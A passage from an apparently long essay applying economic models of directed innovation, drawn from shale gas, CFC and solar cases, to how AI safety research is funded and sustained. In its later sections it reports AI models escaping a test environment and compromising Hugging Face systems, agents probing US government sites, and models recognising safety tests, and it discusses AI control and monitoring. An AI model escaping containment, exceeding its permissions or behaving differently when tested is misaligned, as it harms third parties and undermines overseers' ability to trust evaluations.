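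A value above 1 may still be below 1.5. The estimates of 2 to 3 that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous collected are high enough, but estimates vary with the method used. Papageorgiou and colleagues assumed a particular mathematical form for production, and more flexible methods suggest that substitution may be weaker, especially for companies that make final goods.

Past data also can't show how easily clean energy will replace dirty energy once most power is clean. The first solar panels on a grid can replace coal at midday, but replacing the last coal plant requires another source of power on a windless winter night. Stöckl and Zerrahn (2023), in *Substituting Clean for Dirty Energy*, therefore used a detailed simulation of electricity production to examine shares of clean energy that no country has yet reached. They found that the simple production formulas in economic models can represent the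 complicated patterns in the simulation. This partly answers Pottier, Hourcade and Espagne's objection to such aggregated models.

The formula may be usable even if ε isn't constant. *How constant is constant elasticity of substitution?* (2024) models ε as interacting with the share of clean inputs and finds strong feedback between the two. If so, a subsidy for clean energy changes ε as well as the gap in quality, so an estimate of ε from the start of the transition may be wrong by the end.

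Suppose ε is 3 while clean energy is scarce but falls to 1.25 once clean energy is common. While ε is 3, each doubling in the quality of clean machines would eventually halve dirty output. Once ε falls to 1.25, each doubling would raise dirty output by about 12 percent. If a government ended its carbon tax because the early results looked good, dirty output would start to grow again. If ε instead rises as people build storage and power lines, a temporary policy could achieve more than the early estimates suggest.

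### What could carry over to AI

Finkelstein's finding that companies respond mainly with products that are almost ready probably applies to AI companies. If new rules or large customers demanded safer systems, the companies could quickly spend more on testing and existing methods. The vaccine results give less reason to expect that demand would produce new theories of how to control systems more capable than people.

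A purchase commitment has a similar limitation, because the buyer has to specify in advance what counts as success. This is feasible for a vaccine against certain strains of a disease, and it may be feasible for software that detects a known kind of failure in an AI model. But nobody can yet write a specification for a method that makes all future systems safe, and a company could collect the money by meeting a poor specification.

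The drug elasticities themselves shouldn't be used for AI. Drug companies wait a decade or more between research and approval, and patents let them charge high prices for successful inventions. AI companies release products much faster and often can't stop rivals from copying their methods. Even for drugs, the estimates differ so much that the subsidy they imply ranges from modest to impossibly large.

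Goolsbee's result may carry over better, because few researchers can do advanced AI work and they take years to train. A sudden increase in safety funding would then raise salaries before it raised the number of researchers. But compute is also a main input, and spending on chips doesn't directly raise researchers' pay. If chips are available at a stable price, a safety programme that relies heavily on compute could expand faster than one that relies on hiring. If AI systems take over more of the research, the supply of compute will matter more and the supply of scientists less.

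Myers's $4 million is probably a poor estimate of what it would cost to move an AI researcher into safety, but it is reasonable evidence that researchers tend to stay in their existing areas. Moving from capabilities to safety can be a smaller change than moving between two areas of medicine, since both kinds of AI researcher train models, run experiments and write similar code, but salaries and compute cost more. The estimate also describes scientists who choose their own topics, whereas company managers can reassign a team without persuading each member to apply for a grant, and can move it back just as easily.

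Path dependence may also work differently in AI. Aghion and colleagues found that car makers' research depended on both their own past research and other inventors' work. Ideas spread quickly between AI companies through papers, open software and people who change jobs, so a company's own past may matter less and the state of the whole field more. If so, a funder could influence many companies by improving shared safety knowledge, without redirecting each one.

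There seems to be no estimate of ε between safer and riskier AI systems, and the energy estimates can't be used in its place. The threshold could also be higher than 1.5. It equals 1/(1−α), where α is the share of revenue that goes to machines useful in only one sector. Trained AI models are the closest equivalent to these machines. Chips are more like the workers in the economic model, because they can run either kind of AI system. If the owners of the trained models kept 60 percent of revenue instead of a third, ε would have to be at least 2.5.

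An economist could try to estimate ε from how customers respond when the price of general-purpose agents changes relative to that of narrower tools. If agents became 10 percent more expensive, their use relative to the narrower tools would fall by about 25 percent if ε is 3 and by about 11 percent if ε is 1.25. But AI systems often improve at the same time as their prices change, so the economist would have to separate customers who switched to save money from those who switched because the other product had improved.

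## Case histories of research shifts that lasted or reversed

In the energy model, a shift toward clean research outlasts its subsidy only if clean technology has passed the tipping point when the subsidy ends. No government has tested this in an experiment, but on several occasions a rival technology became cheaper, a ban took effect or support ended, and patents show what many of the researchers did next.

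### Shale gas

Between 2007 and 2018, horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing raised US natural gas production by half. Gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal for the same amount of electricity, so many people hoped it would be a bridge to clean energy. Power companies burned more gas and less coal, and emissions from US electricity fell.

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues found in *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition* (2024) that renewable energy's share of US patent applications fell from 1.9 percent in 2009 to 0.8 percent in 2016. Over the same years, American inventors' green energy patent filings fell from 2,955 to 860.

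The paper explains this by adding gas to the 2012 energy model. Coal and gas plants share much of their equipment, so scientists choose between improving fossil-fuel plants and improving clean ones. Cheap gas enlarges the market for better fossil-fuel plants, which draws scientists to work on them. In the simulation, the boom immediately cuts emissions per unit of electricity by 11.5 percent, but people use 8 percent more electricity because it is cheaper, so total emissions fall by only 4.5 percent. Clean technology then improves less than it would have without the boom, so emissions are higher from about 2023 and 30 to 35 percent higher by 2100.

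If clean technology is good enough when the boom begins, the boom only delays the switch to clean research. If it is too poor, research never switches, with or without the boom. Between these two cases, the boom prevents a switch that would otherwise have happened, which the paper calls a "fossil-fuel trap". Under the policies of 2006 to 2020, the simulated US economy falls into this trap. It escapes if the much larger subsidies of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act are permanent.

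The long-run result is probably too pessimistic because clean technology in the simulation can't improve by more than 2 percent a year, even with every energy scientist working on it. Solar panels became cheaper far faster than that in the 2010s. Acemoglu and colleagues also warn that the simulation measures the effect of the boom and isn't a forecast.

It is uncertain how much of the fall in the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents was due to cheap gas. Across 32 countries, a 1 percent fall in the gas price was associated with a fall of about 0.25 percent in this ratio. The US gas price roughly halved relative to coal, which would imply a 16 percent fall in the ratio. The actual fall was 31 percent, from 1.47 in 2006–10 to 1.02 in 2011–15. By this estimate, gas explains about half of the fall, but the estimate leaves out worldwide price changes and may be too low. The simulation reproduces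 nearly all of the fall with cheap gas as the only large change, so it may overstate the effect of gas.

Several things other than shale gas could explain the fall in green patents. Spain, Germany and Italy cut their solar subsidies between 2008 and 2012, the European carbon price collapsed after the financial crisis, and hopes for a national US climate law faded in 2010. Inventors may also have used up the easier discoveries. Green patents also fell in France and Germany, which do not extract shale gas. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that European inventors sell worldwide and that cheaper gas reached Europe as well. They think Chinese competition in solar panels was not the main cause, because wind patents fell just as much.

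A separate study, *Does the shale gas revolution hinder clean energy innovation?* (2026), estimates that the boom lowered the ratio of green to fossil-fuel patents by 1.60. Acemoglu and colleagues put the entire US ratio before the boom below that figure, so the 2026 study must count patents differently or assume that the ratio would otherwise have risen a lot. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size.

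### The ban on CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Some manufacturers started research on substitutes in the late 1970s. By about 1981 regulation looked unlikely, and the substitutes would have cost two to five times as much as CFCs, so the companies stopped the research.

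In 1987 the richer countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production and use by 1998 and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) compared patents that mention any of the 14 most promising substitutes with patents on other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Relative to these, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent by one method and 135 percent by another. The lower figure is safer because the first method double-counts the many patents that mention several substitutes. The increase was clear by 1989 and kept growing. Of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before.

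The protocol moved a lot of research because it made CFCs so much more expensive, not because inventors were unusually responsive to price. Dugoua cites an early estimate that limiting CFC production would raise CFC prices by 500 to 1,000 percent. On that estimate, a 135 percent increase in patents works out to 0.14 to 0.27 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, which is close to the estimate for gas.

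Dugoua found that patents rose gradually after the signing, which is evidence against the common objection that the industry already had its substitutes and signed because compliance would be cheap. Companies that had been hiding finished inventions should have rushed to patent them in the first few months, before a competitor did. DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, did file some influential patents within weeks, so they probably had a head start. Consumer pressure is also an unlikely cause, since patents rose for substitutes that consumers never encounter. Dugoua knows of no research subsidies for this work.

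In 1990 and 1992, governments agreed to replace the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. Dugoua argues that research made this possible, because each improvement in the substitutes lowered the expected cost of the next cut. The path dependence here worked through political decisions rather than profit.

The protocol doesn't show whether research would have continued without a rule, because the rule stayed in force. The events of 1981 suggest that the research would have stopped.

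### Solar power

From 2000, Germany guaranteed the owners of new solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. This created a large market while solar power was still much more expensive than coal. Chinese manufacturers, with help from local governments and state banks, then built factories on a scale that nobody else matched, and China later became the largest buyer too. By 2017 solar power was cheaper than experts had once expected it to be in 2030. Larger factories were part of the reason, but Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that research and development accounted for about 60 percent of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012.

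The European governments cut their support before solar power could generally compete without it. German installations slumped, but world installations kept growing because other countries, above all China, were subsidising their own. For some years, therefore, global growth did not show that solar could expand without subsidies. A better test came in 2021, when China stopped paying national subsidies for new large solar farms and its installations continued to rise.

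World solar installations have fallen because of a large drop in China, according to Canary Media's *Global solar growth slumped this year* (2026), though the world will still add more solar capacity in 2026 than any other source of power. BloombergNEF's *Renewable Energy Investments Show One Booming Sector* (2026) reports record spending on solar farms with batteries, which kept total renewable investment steady early in the year.

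Solar power has outlasted many of its early subsidies, but solar research has done less well. Climate Home News' *Cleantech patent applications plummet, sparking fears for innovation* (2019) reported that applications for clean power technologies fell by 77 percent between 2011 and 2018. The 2018 figure is probably too low, since databases take years to record all filings (Acemoglu and colleagues stopped at 2016 for this reason). The peak was also unusual, and in 2015 solar patents were still 53 percent above their 2006 level, compared with 16 percent for patents of all kinds. Even so, the fall was real, and the economists Ko and Simons link European subsidy cuts to lower research spending at South Korean solar manufacturers, which exported most of their panels.

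This is hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that a growing market will attract more research. Perhaps price competition left manufacturers with too little profit to pay for research, or the panels had become good enough that better factories mattered more than new inventions. Companies often don't patent improvements to their factories, so patent counts may also understate how much research continued.

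If AI safety followed the same course, companies would keep using the methods a subsidy had paid for but do less work on new ones. That would be fine for Cotton-Barratt's "once-and-done" problems but dangerous for problems that return with each more capable system.

### The United States after the 2025 tax law

The shale gas simulation needed permanent subsidies, but the actual ones lasted about three years. In July 2025, Congress curtailed the Inflation Reduction Act's tax credits, setting a different end date for each technology. The credit for electric cars expired on September 30, 2025, and Infrastructure Brief described a rush of buyers before the deadline. Wind and solar farms that enter service by the end of 2027 can still qualify, as can some later ones, according to a press release by the data company GlobalData that Watts Up With That? published as *Closure of US tax credit transition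 window to reshape wind and solar* (2026). Evidence from 2026 therefore shows what happened to electric cars after their credit ended, but developers are still building large solar farms with support.

US spending on clean energy and transport reached a record $75 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to the *US Q3 2025 Update* from Clean Investment Monitor, a tracking project by the research firm Rhodium Group and MIT. Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports $59 billion for the same quarter a year later, a fall of 22 percent. A rush to buy cars in the 2025 quarter exaggerates this fall, but the 2026 figure is also about 15 percent below the third quarter of 2024.

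Most of the drop came at once. Spending had already fallen to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and a Rhodium analyst told Semafor that the main reason was plunging sales of electric cars.

Other technologies fared differently:

- Demand for heat pumps persisted, as Canary Media's *Heat pumps have so far withstood the death of federal tax credits* (2026) found.
- Sales of solar panels fell, which Gearino (2026), in *Rooftop Solar Is Having a Rough One*, attributes to new tariffs as well as expired credits.
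- Power companies and developers spent $11.1 billion on solar, $6.7 billion on storage and $6.2 billion on wind in the first quarter of 2026, according to CATF's *U.S. clean energy investments* (2026).
- US capacity to make battery cells and solar cells roughly doubled between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to Clean Investment Monitor's *The State of US Clean Energy Supply Chains in 2026* (2026), even though forecasts of demand fell.

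The new factories are weak evidence of a lasting shift, since companies had probably committed to most of them before the law passed. Spending on solar and wind farms may also be temporarily high. *Clean Energy Investment Trends*, from the industry group ACORE, forecasts a record year for clean energy projects in 2026 and possibly weaker interest from 2027. That pattern would fit developers hurrying to meet a deadline, as the car buyers did.

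The tax law isn't the only possible cause of the declines. The government also repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and made permits for renewable energy harder to get. Companies announced fewer new clean-technology factories worldwide. Clean Investment Monitor's *Q3 2026 Update on Global Clean Technology Manufacturing* (2026) puts the total at its lowest since 2019, with the largest fall in China.

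These figures measure spending on equipment and factories, not research. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after inventors file them, and Acemoglu and colleagues allow two years for inventors to respond to a change in prices. The effect of the 2025 law may therefore not be clear in patent data until about 2029.

### Replacement, cost and lasting rules

Based on the energy model, the table compares the cases by whether the favoured technology could replace the old one, whether it was already cheaper, and whether a ban or tax remained in place. The CFC case has two rows because companies had to choose between technologies twice.

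| Episode | Could it replace the old technology? | Was it already cheaper? | Did a ban or tax remain? | What happened to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean power in the US after the shale boom | Partly, since wind and sunshine vary | Mostly not | Almost none | Green patents fell |
| CFC substitutes around 1981 | Yes, after more development | No | Only on spray cans | Companies stopped |
| CFC substitutes after 1987 | Yes, after more development | No | Yes, and it became stricter | Patents more than doubled |
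| Solar power after the European cuts | Partly | Not in most places | A low European carbon price | Patents fell while sales grew |
| US clean technologies after the 2025 law | Varies | Varies | No federal carbon tax | Not yet visible |

The two CFC episodes are the most useful comparison because they involved largely the same industry and molecules, and the substitutes were expensive both times. Research stopped when companies expected no ban and grew for years once they had one, so a credible rule can apparently make up for a large cost disadvantage.

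No case in the table is a clear example of research continuing on its own because a subsidised technology had overtaken its rival. Solar power comes closest, but the evidence for it is from sales rather than patents.

A lasting rule may also fail to sustain research if it never becomes stricter. David Popp found in 2006 that patents on equipment to control sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides rose quickly after the United States, Japan and Germany regulated these pollutants, then returned to their earlier level once companies met the standards. Much AI safety research is also a form of abatement technology, so a fixed safety standard for AI might produce only a few years of research. A standard that tightened as models became more capable would give companies a reason to continue.

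### What AI safety has in common with these cases

Like clean power during the shale boom, AI safety has a competitor that keeps improving for reasons safety funders don't control, such as cheaper chips. Filters and monitors could also act like natural gas. They make current AI systems less harmful, and so more acceptable to customers and regulators. That enlarges the market for those systems and may draw research away from inherently safer designs. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but the possibility is a reason to fund those designs separately while continuing to use filters.

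The CFC case is partly encouraging because the leading AI companies are in a similar position to the chemical companies. A few companies dominated the CFC industry, and each would have lost sales by switching alone, but a common rule removed that disadvantage. The White House Accord has no penalties, however, so it gives AI companies less reason to redirect research than the Montreal Protocol gave chemical companies.

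AI safety lacks other features of the CFC case. Chemists knew roughly which molecules to look at, whereas AI researchers have no agreed list of solutions. Governments could count tonnes of CFCs, but regulators have no comparable measure of AI's danger. Most AI safety work doesn't replace the risky product, so a lasting shift toward safety usually depends on rules or continuing payments.

### Why the cases don't give a success rate

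These episodes are well known partly because of how they turned out. Dugoua calls the Montreal Protocol "one of the rare success stories" of global environmental cooperation. If one attempted shift in five lasted, and economists were five times as likely to study a shift that lasted as one that didn't, 56 percent of the shifts they studied would have lasted, nearly three times the true rate.

So few cases would give only a rough estimate of how often research shifts last, even if they had been chosen at random. If two of four randomly chosen shifts had lasted, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that last would run from about 7 to 93 percent. The energy cases also aren't independent, since the fall in clean patents after 2010 appears in both the shale gas and the solar histories.

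Hindsight also affects which technology counts as the favoured one. In 2010, concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to heat a fluid and drive a turbine, was cheaper than solar panels. By 2017, panels cost a third as much as concentrated solar power. A history of solar support that focused on concentrated solar power would be much less encouraging.

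## Observations of AI research and who pays for safety work

Evidence from AI research would be more useful than any comparison with solar panels or CFCs. Several years of such evidence now exist in paper counts, grant records and AI companies' disclosures. Most of it measures how much safety research people do, but applying the energy model also requires other data.

### Safety's share of papers

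*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model classified each paper as about safety or not, based on its title and abstract. The definition of safety is fairly narrow, covering misalignment and risks from advanced systems but not false statements, bias or fairness. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026, not counting NeurIPS 2026.

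This apparently large shift toward safety didn't shrink the rest of the field. The number of papers on other topics rose from 2,692 in 2019 to 10,980 in 2026. Unlike clean research in the energy model, AI safety has grown by attracting a larger share of a rapidly growing body of new work.

Other counts give very different shares. *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (DailyAI, 2024) reported a count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. The last column of the table gives the conference figure for roughly the same years.

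| Count | Years | What it includes | Safety's share | Share at the three conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown, reported by DailyAI | 2017–2022 | Safety, ethics and related topics, among all AI papers | 2% | 0.7% (2019–2022) |
| Strauss and colleagues | 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and everyday reliability, among generative AI papers | 12.5% | 2.0% (2020–2024) |

A broader definition of safety research, applied to a different set of papers, can raise its measured share sixfold. A funder who wants safety to reach a target share has to define safety research first, because under a broad definition the target may already appear half met.

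The companies' own publications are a worse guide. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The safety share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, which contradicts the two companies' reputations. One reader replied that the count had missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment site. Another objected that AI companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models. If a company published half of its safety work and a tenth of its capabilities work, and half of its publications were about safety, then only a sixth of its research would be about safety.

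In the conference data, dedicated safety organisations and funders had a traceable link to 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but to only 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. Their output rose, but most of the growth came from researchers with no traceable link to them. The 2026 share is probably the most encouraging figure for anyone who hopes that safety research can outlast its subsidies, since most of these outside researchers apparently don't depend on specialised safety money. It is less clear that they would work on the problems that most worry safety funders.

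### Money and compute

Individual AI safety grants with published amounts have totaled about $764 million since 2014. About $335 million of that was granted from 2024 to mid-2026, or roughly $134 million a year. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, this year's investment in AI will exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, which implies roughly $500 billion. On those figures, annual safety grants equal about 0.03 percent of AI investment.

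The comparison exaggerates the gap. Most of the investment buys chips and data centres, many of which serve customers, and the grant figures exclude what AI companies spend on safety themselves. Some government grants are announced budgets that agencies have not yet spent. Counting people instead would avoid some of these problems, but it would still be hard to define who works on safety, since the same engineer may train a model one month and test it for deception the next.

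Gan's 5 percent safety share of compute is only an assumption, and Anthropic's accounts don't include a figure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that one safety measure, monitoring the company's models, takes about 20 percent as much compute as the work being monitored. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute.

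If the monitored work used 30 percent of a company's compute, monitoring would use another 6 percent. This is an ongoing safety tax of the kind Cotton-Barratt described, because monitoring takes more compute as the amount of AI work grows, unless somebody finds a more efficient method. The compute used for monitoring isn't a measure of safety research, though, because a company could run the same monitors for years without learning anything new about safety.

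### When money and papers arrive years apart

In the simplest version of the theory, money attracts researchers. In AI safety, the order varies by topic.

AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model with bad goals, fits the simple version of the model of directed technical change. Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest donor, gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in 2021 and another $10.7 million in 2022. Redwood had a formal research agenda on control by 2023, and other groups began working on it later.

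Work on tests for dangerous capabilities began before most of the grants for it. ARC Evals started in 2022 and Apollo Research in 2023, while nearly all of the roughly $97 million in grants specifically for such tests arrived in 2024 and 2025. Most of this money came from new government institutes, which were responding to a field that already existed.

Preprints on interpretability rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025, although grants earmarked for it total only about $1 million. That is about 37 times as many papers as the average for safety grants would predict, probably because AI companies pay for much of this research themselves and general grants to research groups aren't listed under any topic. The high ratio therefore reflects missing records more than unusually cheap research.

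Because of these lags, comparing each year's grants with the same year's papers is a risky way to estimate how research responds to funding. The comparison would miss control papers that appeared later, and it could credit grants with work on dangerous-capability tests that was already under way.

### Why a share of research is not a quality ratio

The tipping point in the energy model is a value of the quality ratio A_c/A_d. Safety's share of research affects how that ratio changes, but the ratio's current value can't be inferred from that share.

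Suppose 8.3 percent of researchers work on safer AI systems and the rest work on riskier ones. Suppose also that both kinds of research are equally productive, and that a field with all the researchers would improve by 10 percent a period. Safer systems then improve by 0.8 percent a period and riskier ones by 9.2 percent, so the ratio of safer systems' quality to riskier systems' quality falls by about 8 percent each period. This percentage is the same whether riskier systems start out twice as good or twenty times as good, although those two cases need very different subsidies.

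Sales data would be more informative, just as energy use data were for the 2012 model. If safer AI systems earned a tenth as much revenue as riskier ones, the riskier systems would be 5.6 times as good at ε = 3 and 1.5 times as good at ε = 10. The support would have to last 19 periods at ε = 3 and 5 periods at ε = 10. An economist would therefore need to decide which AI products count as safer, then obtain sales figures and an estimate of ε.

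The 8.3 percent share of papers is some evidence about whether safety and capabilities research are complements. If they were, and researchers had settled into the long-run split, so small a share would imply that safety research is 11 times as productive as capabilities research. That is very hard to believe, given how difficult safety results are to check. Either the split is far from settled, or there is much safety research that the market doesn't treat as a necessary complement to capabilities research. Papers are a poor proxy for researchers, but the error would have to be very large to change this conclusion.

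### Safety work that has a buyer

Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues showed that a system could learn a task from people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers then found that the method turned a raw language model into a chatbot that follows instructions, and every leading chatbot now relies on some version of it. The number of preprints on human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, with hardly any grants earmarked for research on these methods.

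This may be AI's best example of a research shift that no longer needs a subsidy. It lasted because the method made products people wanted to buy. That demand also makes it hard to say how much of the later work still counts as safety research.

The conference count gives a rough idea of how much of the other safety work might sell. The grouping below, by likely payer, is approximate, and another 84 papers, on subjects such as policy and interactions among AI agents, don't fit it.

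| Safety topics | Papers, 2019–2026 | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, resistance to attacks, red-teaming, safeguards | 1,240 | AI companies and their business customers |
| Interpretability, oversight, monitoring, tests for dangerous capabilities | 929 | Some AI companies, governments and donors |
| Scheming and deception, theory of agents, control, models built to misbehave for study | 75 | Mostly donors |

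More than half of the papers are on topics with an obvious commercial use, and about 3 percent are on topics with hardly any. The real imbalance is smaller, because researchers publish much of the less commercial work in reports, workshops and blog posts that the count leaves out.

Investors also see a market for security. Of about $268 million in known venture investment in AI safety start-ups, four fifths went to companies that protect AI systems from attack or test how well they resist it. One of them, Protect AI, raised $108.5 million before the security company Palo Alto Networks bought it. Goodfire, which works on interpretability, raised $50 million. These investments reflect what investors expect customers to buy, and some of those expectations will be wrong.

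Customers have similar priorities. The Singapore Consensus names reliability and security concerns as leading obstacles to adopting AI agents. A company that made its agents more dependable should therefore win business. But a customer who cites safety as a reason for not buying hasn't yet shown that they would pay more for it.

The same document also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. On sexual abuse imagery, for example, it describes the science as fairly mature and adoption as the main obstacle. More research grants would do little to increase adoption. Companies need a reason to use what researchers have already found, which the tax provides in the energy model.

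The law gives AI companies some reason to pay for safety work. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* that explains how its safety practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These legal duties create steady demand for risk assessments and documentation, but they create demand for research only where a company can't comply using its existing methods.

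Insurance is a weaker source of demand for safety work. An insurer that charged careless companies more would give them a financial reason to invest in safety, but in 2025 some American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A company without cover bears its own losses, which gives it some incentive to be careful, but no insurer is comparing its safety methods with a rival's and setting premiums accordingly.

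OpenAI is paying for its new safety monitoring without a direct buyer. It doesn't plan to bill customers for the extra compute, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The monitoring started after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A year earlier, containing a company's own AI agents might have seemed like work for donors to fund. The breach gave OpenAI its own reasons to pay for it, so safety work can quickly go from unsaleable to saleable when a risk becomes a loss.

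### How far safety rises with capability

If safety improved automatically as models became more capable, there would be little reason to subsidise it. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested whether it does, using dozens of language models. The paper combined each model's results on standard tests into a single capability score, then measured how strongly results on various safety tests correlated with that score. Many popular safety tests correlated strongly, including a well-known test of truthfulness, while tests of bias correlated much less. More capable models did worse on tests of dangerous knowledge because they knew more.

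The evidence since then points to a similar mixture, with more bad news about agents:

- The Singapore Consensus, citing Rabanser and colleagues (2026), notes consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and which real tasks they perform reliably.
- GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The company delayed the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported.
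- Better models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, according to the Singapore Consensus. Defenders can use this to repair the software and attackers can use it to break in.

More capable models can also recognise safety tests. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model recognised a test in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1 percent of transcripts from real-world use. When safety scores rise with capability, part of the rise may therefore come from models getting better at spotting tests. This would make the correlations in *Safetywashing* harder to interpret if somebody repeated the study today.

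None of these findings measures the spillover from safety research into capabilities, which could defeat a subsidy. This spillover can be expressed as λ, the capability progress a safety researcher makes by accident, as a fraction of what a capabilities researcher makes on purpose. If λ is 0.4, moving ten people from capabilities to safety slows capabilities research by the work of six people, but hiring ten newcomers into safety speeds it up by the work of four. The conference data suggest that safety has grown mainly through new work, so even with a moderate λ, this growth could have advanced capabilities.

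λ surely varies by topic. It was probably high for human feedback, which helped to create the market for chatbots, and it should be close to zero for a test that only detects deception. To measure it, a researcher could give two similar teams the same compute, one for a safety method and one for ordinary capabilities work, and compare the resulting models on capability tests that neither team had seen.

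### Pledges of compute and budgets

In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligent AI. The pledge was a voluntary way of steering research toward safety, and for a while it drew prominent researchers into a new team. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into the pledge, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

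The wording would have weakened the pledge even if OpenAI had kept it. A fifth of the compute secured by 2023 is a fixed amount, while the company's total compute was growing fast. If the total doubled every year, the promised amount would fall from 20 percent of it at the start to just over 1 percent after four years, and would average 3.7 percent. If the total doubled every six months, as Gan assumes for the takeoff period, the average would be about 0.4 percent. (The shares would be somewhat higher if "secured" included large orders of chips that had yet to arrive.)

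In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Spending set as a share of the budget would at least grow with it. But the call was not binding, and the effort needed to meet it depends on what counts as safety research. The ratio of safety to other research has to rise by a factor of 3.5 if 12.5 percent of research is already about safety, and by a factor of 24.5 if only 2 percent is.

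No outside party enforces a pledge that a company makes to itself, and the pledge doesn't change the company's incentives. In terms of the energy model, the pledge moves some scientists without changing the relative profit of the two fields.

### Grants that ended or changed purpose

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was nearly a test of whether researchers stay in AI safety when a large grant programme ends. Its charity, the FTX Future Fund, had given at least $18.7 million to the field in a few months, and some recipients later had to return grants.

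Safety research kept growing after FTX collapsed. The three conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022, 101 in 2023 and 370 in 2024. This doesn't show that the field could manage without donors, because FTX grants made up only about 8 percent of the recorded total for 2022 and 2023, and other donors gave the rest. The release of ChatGPT in the same month as the collapse also drew a lot of attention to the subject.

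A grant can also have lasting effects that the donor didn't intend. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in general support, which was more than two thirds of the funder's spending on technical AI safety that year. OpenAI, then a non-profit research group, went on to become one of the leading developers of more capable AI. The grant didn't cause that by itself, and it may have given safety concerns more influence inside OpenAI. But if the $30 million is counted as safety spending, some of that spending probably paid for capabilities research.

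Since about 2023, governments have taken over much of the funding. Britain has committed about $159 million through its AI institute and related programmes and another $74 million through its research agency ARIA, while Canada and Australia have smaller programmes. This money has made tests for dangerous capabilities one of the better-funded parts of the field. The programmes' purpose has also shifted. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American equivalent dropped "safety" from its name. Work on cyberattacks has benefited from the change. Most of the programmes' budgets haven't run out yet, so it is too early to say whether they will last.

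### Training pauses and review rules

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 went further than a pledge because they stopped some capabilities work. After the Hugging Face breach, the company paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources toward safety. When the company moved its work to more secure computer systems, it moved safety and alignment projects first.

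So the direction of research did change for a time, though the change was small if one counts only the two-week pause, which is less than 4 percent of a year. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, describing the pause as a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. Anthropic, however, said it had no need to slow down, so OpenAI was losing time relative to at least one close rival.

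In September, OpenAI paused training again after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged. Training resumed on October 1. A pause that ends when new safeguards are ready gives a company a strong reason to finish those safeguards quickly, but much less reason to continue slower, more basic research.

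The rules that came out of the pauses may last longer. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, staff use, and public release. Training of the most advanced models now takes place without live internet access, and each model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, would go further and require structured safety documentation before any such training run continues. The company's long-term aim is full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough.

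A review rule could sustain research in a way that a pause can't. Each more capable model raises new questions, so evidence that satisfied reviewers last time may not be enough next time. In effect the standard keeps tightening, unlike the fixed limits on power-plant pollution. The rule works this way only if reviewers stop models that fall short. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that OpenAI was willing to hold a model back at least once, soon after embarrassing incidents and under pressure from politicians.

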